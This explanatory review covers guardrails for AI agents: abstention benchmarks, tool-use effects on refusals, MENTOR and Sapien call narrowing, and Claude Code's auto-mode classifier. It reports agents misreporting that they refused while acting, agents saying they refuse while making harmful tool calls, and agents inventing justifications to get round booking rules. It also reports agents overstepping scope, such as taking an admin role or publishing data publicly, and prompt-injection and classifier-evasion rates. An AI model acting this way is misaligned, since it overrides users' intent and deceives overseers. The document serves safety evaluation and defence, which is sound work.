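AgentAbstain is a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. Each pair contains one task that the agent should carry out and a nearly identical one that it should not. In one pair, the user asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a policy document, and asks the agent to check the version first. In the task that the agent should not carry out, the file's metadata gives the version as 2024 but the official registry gives it as 2025. Other pairs involve a missing detail, contradictory instructions, a broken tool or an unexpectedly serious consequence.

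An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. When a task involves changing something, Liu and colleagues inspect the tool calls to see whether the agent took the critical action, and they use a language model to judge whether its final message refuses or asks for clarification. To pass the task it shouldn't carry out, the agent must avoid the critical action and also refuse or ask for clarification in that message.

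Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 59.5% of pairs correct, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1% of those they should not have. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting. The models were no more careful with tasks that would change something, such as sending an email, than with tasks that only asked for information.

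Missing information explains only some of the failures. In tasks where the problem came to light during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned evidence of it. In three runs, models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

The 59.1% figure makes agents look somewhat more reckless than they were, because in 17.8% of runs where the agent should have held back, it didn't take the critical action but also didn't refuse or ask. That leaves the user uninformed, but does less damage than acting. In 19.7% of runs the agent simply went ahead, and in 2.6% it acted and then claimed that it had refused. The benchmark shows that agents act too readily, but because it also counts asking for clarification as holding back, it doesn't show that refusing is better than asking.

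The results are also weak evidence about models released since May 2026, because the trend from older to newer models differed between families. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than older ones, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back.

### Tool use weakens refusals

Giving a model tools can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. Takehi and colleagues tested 11 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, on three sets of harmful requests. They ran each model with and without four simple tools for examining the image, such as zooming in and reading text. On average, the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse rose from about 32% without tools to 38% with them, an increase of 5.7 percentage points. The share rose for every model, by 2.3 points for GPT-5.4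 and by 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo.

One proposed cause of the failures is that tool results accumulate between the harmful request and the model's answer. Failures did increase with the number of tool calls, but this is weak evidence, because a model that is about to refuse has little reason to call a tool. Repeating the original request and image just before the model answered was a better test, and it lowered the failure rate by 7.6%. The content of the tool results seems to matter little, since a fake zoom tool that returned the unchanged image produced almost the same failure rate as a real one.

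*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found that a model can refuse in words while making the harmful tool call it says it won't make. In one case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection rules while its tool calls queried clinical data and exported a document. All six models tested did this at least occasionally. When the instructions explicitly told the models to check that each call was authorised, 219 such cases remained. Most of the scenarios used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. The scoring also looks for a refusal only in the final message, so in some cases the model may have fetched the data first and then declined to pass it on.

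Cartagena and Teixeira also found that models attempted forbidden calls just as often with a guardrail blocking them as without one. This isn't very surprising, since a model learned of the guardrail only when one of its calls was denied. Developers therefore can't count on a guardrail to discourage attempts, and it has to stop each one.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured the same gap by giving five open models matching requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe call once it had tools. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and were well below frontier capability.

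An internal pattern of activity associated with refusing was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, mostly because the model made no call at all rather than a safer one. Strengthening this pattern seems to make a model stop but do little to help it revise its action.

### Work left half done

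The most serious objection to halting is that it can leave a task in a worse state than either finishing it or never starting. Suppose an agent is moving customers' addresses from an old database table to a new one. It copies 10,000 at a time and deletes each batch from the old table after copying it. After the last batch, it will switch the company's website to the new table. Halfway through, a guardrail flags the repeated deletions and ends the run. The website still reads the old table, so half the customers appear to have no address. Some of them type their addresses in again, and those entries go into the old table, where they may conflict with the copies in the new one.

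Every action that ran was permitted, and the guardrail blocked exactly what its rule prohibited. The system needed a policy that any migration that starts must finish or be reversed. A monitor that can only halt execution can't enforce this policy, for the same reason that it can't make Schneider's seller provide the service.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agent safety methods, reports that even when guardrails intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. Agents would have failed some of the other tasks without any guardrail, so this figure doesn't measure how many failures the blocking caused.

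One remedy is to make the whole migration a single transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. Ligatti and colleagues show that an edit automaton can do this by recording the actions and releasing them together at the end. Databases can do the same for changes within one database, but not for emails the agent sends or payments it makes along the way.

Refusing earlier also avoids much of the problem. In one AgentAbstain task, the user asked the agent to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed this out. The contradiction was in the request from the start, so refusing or asking a question before cancelling would have left the user with a valid ticket. In 63% of the benchmark's pairs, the agent could have recognised the problem from the request or the list of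 tools, before making any calls. In the rest, it had to use tools to discover the problem, but many tools only read information, and an agent can call those before it changes anything.

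## Narrowing a tool call, and whether a nearest safe version exists

An agent that has not changed anything yet can often narrow its call instead of refusing. Under the filter formula, a robot narrows its action by moving at the safe speed closest to the requested one. To do the same for the log directory, a guardrail would need a way to measure the distance between commands. Krasowski and colleagues warn that such a measure may not exist, especially when an agent chooses among separate options instead of from a continuous range.

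### Comparing commands by text, permissions, effects and purpose

Suppose the agent proposes `rm -r /srv/logs`, which deletes the whole directory. A narrower version is:

`find /srv/logs/billing -name '*.gz' -mtime +30 -delete`

This command deletes only the billing service's compressed logs that have been unchanged for more than 30 days. Changing one character, the plus sign to a minus, makes it delete the logs from the last 30 days and keep the old ones. A twenty-line Python script that checks each file's name and age could delete exactly the same files as the original command while sharing almost no text with it.

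*LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025) tested how well various methods recognise equivalent commands in Bash, the usual command language on Linux, using 300 equivalent and 300 non-equivalent pairs. Three measures of textual similarity recognised only 20% to 46% of the equivalent pairs. Running both commands and having GPT-4 compare the outputs recognised 91%, and judged 95% of all the pairs correctly. The non-equivalent pairs came from matching commands for unrelated tasks, so these results are little evidence of how well the methods handle near misses like the plus and the minus. *Execution-Based Evaluation of Natural Language to Bash and PowerShell for Incident Remediation* (2024) gives a real near miss. A model asked to list files by size produced `ls -lh *.dat | sort -k5`, which looks right but lists the files in the wrong order,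 because the `h` prints sizes in a form like "1.1K" that this `sort` command doesn't order by size.

A guardrail could instead compare the permissions each command needs. The narrower deletion needs access to one team's folder instead of the whole directory, which reduces the risk. But the plus and minus versions need identical permissions. On Linux, a program that lacks permission to delete a file may also have permission to empty it, which destroys the contents just the same.

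A better measure of the distance between two commands compares their effects. For two deletions, it could be the number of files that one removes and the other keeps. But *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (2021) points out that no general procedure can determine from the text alone whether two Bash commands are equivalent, because Bash can express any computation. A guardrail could run both commands in an isolated environment, though it would still have trouble measuring their side effects.

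Even with a perfect measure of effects, the nearest safe command can be a bad choice. Suppose the directory holds 10,000 files, other teams need 500 of them, and deleting 400 old ones would free enough space. The safe deletion closest to the agent's command removes all 9,500 files that nobody needs, because minimal intervention preserves as much of the agent's command as possible, and that command was far too broad.

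The user asked for disk space, so moving the logs to other storage is an excellent substitute, although it uses a different command and needs access to another machine. A measure that ignores the user's purpose can accept replacements that are safe but useless. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) gives its revising model the example of a request to heat an electronic device in a microwave. The revised action puts the device on a table, which is safe but doesn't heat it. The prompt in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* instead instructs the agent to work toward the user's legitimate goal.

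The safety margin of Pandya and colleagues can rank replacements by how safe they are, but not by how well they preserve the request.

### How MENTOR decides what to change

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses written rules to determine which parts of a call must change, which avoids measuring the distance between calls. Its guardrail is for agents whose work follows a manual, such as a company's business travel rules. In the paper's example, a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago. The manual requires the agent to check the trip's distance before any booking and forbids flights of less than 500 km. It allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat.

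Language models first translate the manual into linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events.

| Requirement | In temporal logic | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Check the distance first | ¬(train ∨ flight) W checked | No booking until the agent has checked the distance |
| No short flights | G(short → G ¬flight) | Once a check returns less than 500 km, no flight from then on |
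| Finish the job | F(train confirmed ∨ flight confirmed) | A booking must succeed before the run ends |

The third formula is necessary because an agent that checked the distance and then stopped would satisfy the other two. Each formula applies to one route at a time, so checking the distance to Chicago does not permit a booking to Montreal.

One model writes the formulas, and another writes sample sequences of calls and labels each as compliant or not. A program compares the formulas' results with the labels and returns any mismatches to the models. A third model resolves those that remain.

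MENTOR then turns the formulas into a game between the agent, which chooses calls, and the environment, which chooses their results. In each position, it marks a call as unsafe if the call breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable. The second case is like the car near the wall, which is outside the safe set before it crashes. MENTOR marks a call as progressing if it helps to fulfil an open duty, such as the requested booking. At the start, both kinds of booking and ending the run are unsafe, while the distance check counts as progressing. The agent may make any safe call, even one that doesn't bring it closer to finishing.

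The game covers which tool the agent calls, but not the arguments, which can have endlessly many values. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, handles those. For this flight, the condition is:

origin = Toronto ∧ destination = Chicago ∧ (class ≠ business ∨ business allowed)

The user gave no urgent reason, so "business allowed" is false and the class cannot be business. The repaired call keeps the route and changes the class to economy. The full example follows.

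| Step | Agent's call | MENTOR's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a train | Block, and suggest checking the distance first |
| 2 | Book a flight | Block for the same reason |
| 3 | Check the distance | Allow; the result is 700 km |
| 4 | Book a business-class flight | Block, and suggest economy on the same route |
| 5 | Book an economy flight | Allow; the airline confirms the booking |

After step 5, no duty is open and the agent may end the run.

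Step 4 narrows the call precisely, changing only the value that broke a rule. This precision comes from the rules, not from a measure of closeness. The condition as written above would also accept a first-class ticket, so something else has to direct the repair towards economy. Other designs require a larger change. *LCO* (2026), for example, generates alternatives with a prompt that forbids reusing the original tool, which would rule out this repair.

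MENTOR leaves the agent to make the repaired call. In the text version, it sends the agent the rule that the call broke and a suggested call. After an allowed call, it adds a reminder of any duty that is still open.

The token version acts earlier, while the model is still writing the call. A language model writes in tokens, or short pieces of text, and gives each possible next token a probability. MENTOR sets this probability to zero for tokens that can only lead to an unsafe tool, and raises it for tokens that lead to a progressing call. Suppose that at step 1 the model gives 70% to a token that begins a booking, 10% to one that begins the distance check and 20% to everything else. MENTOR sets the booking token to zero and adds 0.5, the amount in Anand and colleagues' tests, to the distance check. After rescaling, the check has a 75% chance. If the agent still doesn't make the check, the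 bonus doubles at the next step, which raises the chance to 85% if the model's own probabilities stay the same. Because this method limits each argument separately, it can still allow a forbidden combination, so MENTOR also checks the finished call.

### How often agents followed the manual

Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with three other guardrails. AgentSpec enforces fixed rules, which in this test came from MENTOR's translation process. Progent uses a language model to write rules for individual calls and update them during the task. DynaGuard is a language model that judges each call. The table shows the share of 47 company operations tasks, such as installing software, that the small open model Gemma 4 passed in all five runs.

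| Guardrail | Tasks passed in all five runs |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| AgentSpec | 62% |
| Progent | 47% |
| DynaGuard | 28% |
| MENTOR, text version | 72% |
| MENTOR, token version | 57% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so MENTOR's lead over AgentSpec is uncertain from these results alone. In another comparison on 43 of the tasks, AgentSpec outperformed MENTOR with the larger model Qwen3.6, 77% to 70%. Gemma 4 passed 25% of the retail tasks in that comparison with MENTOR, and the same share with AgentSpec when AgentSpec's own method generated the rules.

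The improvement over having no guardrail is more consistent. With the text version, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 62% to 77% on the operations tasks and from 34% to 61% on airline tasks. Llama 3.1, an older model with 8 billion parameters, often ignored the suggestions. It passed 9% of the tasks in which the agent treats patients with the text version and 42% with the token version, which doesn't depend on the model following suggestions.

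The guarantee depends on an accurate translation. Formulas that agree with all the sample sequences can still misstate the manual, and a weaker translator can greatly lower the pass rate. Llama 3.1 passed 38% of the operations tasks in all three runs with rules from Claude Opus 5, but only 9% with rules from Claude Sonnet.

MENTOR also needs a labelling model to turn requests and free-text results into facts that the formulas can use, such as whether a distance is under 500 km. A wrong label leads to a wrong verdict even if the logic is sound. One agent passed 80% of the patient tasks in all three runs when GPT-4.1 did the labelling, but at most 7% when any of five open models did it without special training. A small model that Anand and colleagues trained for labelling raised the figure to 68%.

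The third limit is that MENTOR checks tool calls but not what the agent writes to people. Anand and colleagues therefore consider it unsuitable for work that requires dialogue, which excludes much of customer service. MENTOR also cannot check whether an agent has described a risky action accurately when asking for permission.

### When the smallest change leads nowhere

A filter that makes the smallest possible correction at every moment can still keep a machine from ever reaching its goal. MENTOR addresses this known weakness of minimal intervention by requiring that a booking eventually succeed.

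Notomista and Saveriano (2021), in *Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets*, simulate a system with a goal at (0, 0) and one round obstacle of radius 1 centred at (0, 3). Without a filter, the system at (x, y) moves with velocity (−6x, −y), which takes it to the goal. At the top of the obstacle, (0, 4), this velocity is (0, −4), which points straight into the obstacle. The smallest safe correction cancels this velocity completely, so a robot that reaches that point stops.

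A small push to the side does not free the robot. At (0.1, 3.995), which is still on the obstacle's edge, the filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the obstacle. The remaining velocity carries the robot back towards (0, 4) at about 0.2 units per second. To get round the obstacle, the robot would have to move away from the centre line, which requires a larger correction than the filter makes.

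Control engineers call such a resting point an undesired equilibrium, because it doesn't exist without the filter. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) showed this happening with a standard controller that combines safety and goal-seeking in one minimisation. Filters can also make a machine loop endlessly, and *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) describes predicting such side effects as still challenging.

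*When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a filter can even keep one quantity safe while another grows without limit. A guardrail on the shared server might do this by turning every deletion into a move to another folder on the same disk. It would never lose a record, but the disk would keep filling until the services on it failed.

A blocked agent can get stuck like the robot. Blocking a call leaves the outside world unchanged, so the call that looked best before may still look best. In one airline task that Anand and colleagues describe, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls by Gemma 4, including harmless searches, because it applied a user-confirmation rule to calls the rule didn't cover. The history DynaGuard received included the calls that had run but not those it had blocked, so it kept returning the same explanation. In another task, where the user wanted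 business class but had no urgent reason for it, AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but suggested no alternative. In five runs, the agent booked no flight.

For robots, one remedy is to change what the controller requests instead of changing the filter. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) trained the underlying controller to work with its filter. Before the training, some simulated paths got stuck at the edge of a round obstacle, but afterward all of them reached the goal.

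An agent can change its next request without retraining, because it can read why the last one failed. MENTOR therefore suggests a call that is allowed and makes progress. It also blocks the agent from ending the run while a duty is open, although in the tests it lifted this block after 25 calls. Neither measure guarantees a booking, since every flight may be full or the agent may ignore the advice. MENTOR cannot make the agent act, just as the monitor in Schneider's example cannot make the seller act.

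The content of the advice matters too. In the business-class task, the booking tool rejected the call and indicated that business class required an urgent reason. Agents without a guardrail then often invented one. MENTOR's suggestion to book economy gave agents a legitimate next step.

The system prompt in *SHE* (2026) takes the opposite approach and tells the agent not to retry a blocked action through another tool or route. The instruction discourages evasion, but an agent that took it literally might also avoid moving the logs to other storage after a guardrail blocked their deletion.

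### Permissions for a single task

A guardrail can also narrow an agent's options before the agent proposes anything. *SafeMCP* (2026) predicts the result of each call and removes any tools that could cause irreversible harm at the next step, and the agent continues the task with the rest. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the tools' arguments as well, by generating a separate permission policy for every task.

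Suppose a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. A simple list of permitted tools must include the one that sends money, so it allows the agent to send any amount to anyone. Sapien's policy requires the agent to read the transactions first, then allows a payment only if the recipient and the amount match a transaction from the past week. The agent's permissions therefore depend on what it has already done and read.

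A language model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent has read anything else. This protects the policy from prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to divert the agent from the user's task by planting instructions in text it reads. When a request depends on a document for its details, as in "do the tasks on my to-do list", Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it once the agent has fetched the document.

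When Sapien blocks a call, it returns the condition that failed, and the agent has to propose something else. Like MENTOR, Sapien has no measure of distance. It classifies each call as permitted or not and doesn't rank the permitted ones.

Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent. They counted an attack as blocked only if they found no permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 short tasks, Sapien blocked 93% to 95% of attacks, depending on the model, and lists of permitted tools blocked 83% to 87%. The difference was larger on Toolathlon, where tasks are longer and attacks misuse tools that the task itself needs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien blocked 65% of attacks there and the lists blocked 32%. Without an attacker, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo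 tasks than agents with no policy.

On Toolathlon, the agent resolved 84% of Sapien's blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, agents followed only 17 of 54 blocked calls with an allowed one, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a block failed. Most of those blocks stopped the call that completes the task, such as changing a scheduled payment, and no other call could do the same job. A policy could also fail over a detail, for instance by expecting "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". If the boundary wrongly excludes the only call that would complete the task, the agent has no narrower version to try.

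The log directory would be a hard case for Sapien. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that vague requests lead to broad policies, and a request to free disk space doesn't specify which files to delete. The policy could restrict deletion to files that belong to the user's own service, but nothing in the request supports a 30-day limit. Sapien also works best with narrow tools. It can easily check the arguments of a tool that deletes one named file, but it would have to analyse a whole program to check a tool that runs arbitrary code.

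### What would show that a useful distance exists

MENTOR and Sapien both narrow what agents do without computing a distance, so useful narrowing may not need one. A distance would still help when there is no manual and several safe replacements are available, as on the shared server.

Researchers could test a proposed distance by collecting risky calls that have several safe replacements, running each replacement on a copy of the environment, and asking people who know the task to rank the results. *AgentBoundary* (2026) is a starting point. It counts stopping as over-refusal only if a safe action was available at that step, so its test cases have to establish whether a safe action exists, though not which one is closest.

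The proposed distance would have to predict people's rankings better than textual similarity does, including when two calls differ only by a plus or minus sign. It would also have to work on tools its designers did not use to develop it. If people disagree about whether deleting old logs or moving them better serves the request, no formula can recover a single right answer.

Besides ranking individual calls well, the distance would have to help agents complete more whole tasks, with no more violations, than they would with a guardrail that offers any safe call a capable model suggests. The robot behind the obstacle shows why good rankings are not enough. Such an improvement seems most achievable for narrow tools, such as a payment tool that takes an amount or a deletion tool that takes a list of files. For a shell that accepts any program, no method can always determine even whether two commands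 do the same thing.

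## Asking the user first, or letting a classifier decide

The request to free disk space doesn't specify which logs the agent may delete, so the agent can ask the user. If the other teams agreed last week to clear the whole directory, for example, the user can approve the original command and it runs unchanged. Narrowing or blocking the command would have prevented that. Asking also requires no manual and no measure of distance between commands, and the user learns what the agent intends to do before the agent does it.

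Users can approve only actions they have authority over, so on a shared server a user's "yes" can't replace another team's consent. It also means little if the user didn't read the command.

### What OpenAI asks of its agents

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models, OpenAI (2025) calls it impractical to confirm every step of a long task. Instead, the agent and the user agree in advance on a scope, which covers the goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop for approval.

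In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks an agent to book a business trip to London. The agent replies with a single summary: flights from San Francisco, three nights near Canary Wharf, a total budget of $4,000 and all bookings made within 24 hours. Once the user agrees, the agent can make every booking without asking anything else. If the only suitable flights take the total to $4,300, it has to ask again, even if it is sure the user would pay.

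Another example combines asking with narrowing the action. A user wants the agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In the recommended reply, the agent offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. OpenAI also wants agents to lean towards asking before an action with serious consequences when the user may have made a mistake, or when an instruction may have come from pasted text the user didn't read closely. But it warns that if the scope is too narrow and agents ask users to confirm trivial actions, users could get into the habit of approving everything.

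On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a version built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the two similar in practice. Under the new version, the model should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. The principle on controlling side effects also moves from the "root" level, which nobody can override, to the user level, where an explicit instruction can override it.

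Neither version gives a threshold for when to ask. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the guidance on side effects as a list of considerations to balance against finishing the task quickly. The Spec is also more a target than a description of how the models behave now. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version.

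### Whether people read the prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, and a careful reader would have approved nearly all of them too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. They evidently do engage with some questions, although a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

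An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

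The testers refused 143 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, a second model that judges each tool call before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, and the rest of this table is derived from those figures.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

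These testers would have added almost nothing as a second check behind the classifier. They refused six of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 5%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue only partly explains why testers approved dangerous commands, since they approved about five out of six even early in a session.

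The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose and knew less about what a command might damage than a developer would at work. The 89% also means little without a false positive rate, because a guardrail that blocks everything would catch 100%. Anthropic measured false positives separately, on other data. Anthropic also sells the product, and it published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. A gap this wide is unlikely to disappear on real projects, but it could shrink considerably.

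Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions manually and 2.4% of those where the classifier decided.

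This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose which mode to work in. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns the classifier off and checks each call by hand when the work involves production infrastructure. If many users do the same, the manually approved sessions contain riskier work and would show more serious harm even if manual review worked well.

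By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Without a classifier, these users would often have no check at all.

### How auto mode decides

The mode that uses the classifier is called auto mode. Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Suppose the agent on the shared server is Claude Code, and it proposes `rm -r /srv/logs`.

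Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set for allowing, denying or asking about particular calls. It suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python script, because a script can do almost anything. Most read-only actions and most edits to files in the working directory then pass automatically. The deletion is neither, so it goes to the classifier.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first flags or allows each call with a single token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Allowed calls run, but if a call is flagged, the classifier processes the same input again and reasons step by step before it decides. Most calls clear the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only on the few flagged calls.

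The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from arguing for its action, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved it. Leaving out the results protects the classifier from prompt injection. A separate program scans those results and adds a warning for the agent if it finds a likely injection.

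This design also hides useful facts from the classifier. If the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up. Anthropic tried other combinations and found that adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it let through the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

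The classifier is instructed to judge a command by what it would do rather than how it is written. If the agent writes a Python script that assembles a shell command, the classifier should evaluate the assembled command. It should also treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. In a case from Anthropic's incident log that resembles the log directory example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches from the remote copy of the code. Auto mode is meant to block this because the user may have been referring only to local branches.

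According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier by default blocks permanently destroying files that existed before the session. That rule covers both the original command and the narrower deletion of old billing logs. The user can lift the block by naming both the action and what makes it dangerous, for example by saying that the agent may permanently delete the billing service's compressed logs more than 30 days old. A general "you can delete things" is not enough, and an approval normally covers only one action.

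The user can also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't touch this week's logs". The classifier then blocks calls that would break it, even if its default rules would allow them. It rereads the limit from the conversation at every check, so the limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message. A fixed rule in the settings still applies after the conversation is shortened.

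### What happens after a block

Anthropic calls its approach deny-and-continue. When auto mode blocks an action, the tool call returns the reason and tells the agent to find a safer path, not a way around the block. On the server, the agent might look for old package caches or ask the user which logs it may delete. It may also not follow the instruction. Unlike ReGuard, auto mode has no fallback of its own, so any revision has to come from the agent.

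In one internal incident, Anthropic asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, but the agent chose a role with full administrative control. In another, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked both actions. After the second block, the user decided what to do next.

After three consecutive blocks, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. An unattended run may have nobody to ask. In Anthropic's original design, such a run ended at the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. This avoids leaving work half done, but it also lets an unattended agent make any number of further attempts.

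### Error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of tool calls: 10,000 real calls by its own employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions allowed | Data leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
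| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false positives by a factor of about 20, but it clears some dangerous calls that the first stage had flagged.

The 17% false negative rate means the classifier missed about nine of the 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic found only cases where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

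In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change). The classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix such errors by changing the instructions, but every change did more harm than good. The company concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

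In later tests of deliberate attacks, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier. The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks, including a set Anthropic never saw, fell from 12% to 7%.

In tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several agents. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the classifier had little left to stop. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are better evidence of the value of an automated reviewer. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, Codex's own reviewer. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, which it also uses to help secure agents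 that it runs persistently.

### A session of 500 calls

A false positive rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but a long session gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake. Suppose an agent makes 500 harmless calls, the classifier checks all of them, and its errors are independent. If every false positive ended the run, the chance of reaching the end would be:

0.996⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

About seven in eight such sessions would end early even though the agent had done nothing wrong. With deny-and-continue, the same errors add little work. A session has an expected 500 × 0.004 = 2 false positives, and by Anthropic's account each one usually requires one retry, so the session takes about 502 attempts instead of 500.

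A false positive rate can still be too high under deny-and-continue. The first stage alone would wrongly block about 42 of the 500 calls, so the session would probably reach the limit of 20 denials before it was halfway through.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A classifier that doesn't recognise a company's internal server will probably block every upload to it. At the same average error rate, clustered errors leave more sessions uninterrupted but interrupt others repeatedly. If errors were independent, the chance of three false positives in a row at any point in the session would be about 1 in 30,000. Three consecutive blocks therefore suggest either that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems or that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous, and either is a good reason to bring in a person.

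Retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get through. If the classifier misses 17% of such actions and its errors are independent, an agent that makes three dangerous attempts has a 43% chance (1 − 0.83³) of getting at least one past it. The real figure should be lower if the agent heeds the reason for the block and tries something safer. A limit on attempts still matters, so it is a concern that unattended runs now continue past theirs.

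### When a question is worth the interruption

Asking pays off when the harm it prevents outweighs the interruption. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if it runs, c the chance that the user notices the mistake when asked, and k the cost of interrupting. The agent should then ask when:

p × c × L > k

If a routine command has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a mistake would take ten hours to repair, and the user catches 13.6% of mistakes, as the testers did, then asking saves about five seconds on average, barely enough time to read the command. If a deletion on a shared server has a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong and the same repair time, and the user catches half of such mistakes, asking saves 15 minutes on average. Apart from the 13.6%, these numbers are invented, but no plausible choice would justify asking about every command. Each extra prompt also seems to make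 people less attentive to the next one, so needless questions lower c for the questions that matter.

The cost k depends heavily on whether anyone is there to answer. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck about an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. If it had stopped to ask a question at 10:05, it might have done nothing all night. An agent can avoid this by asking before it starts, as in the London example.

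Some people who rely on auto mode still make certain decisions themselves. The Nuro engineer checks each of the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before it goes out. The platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

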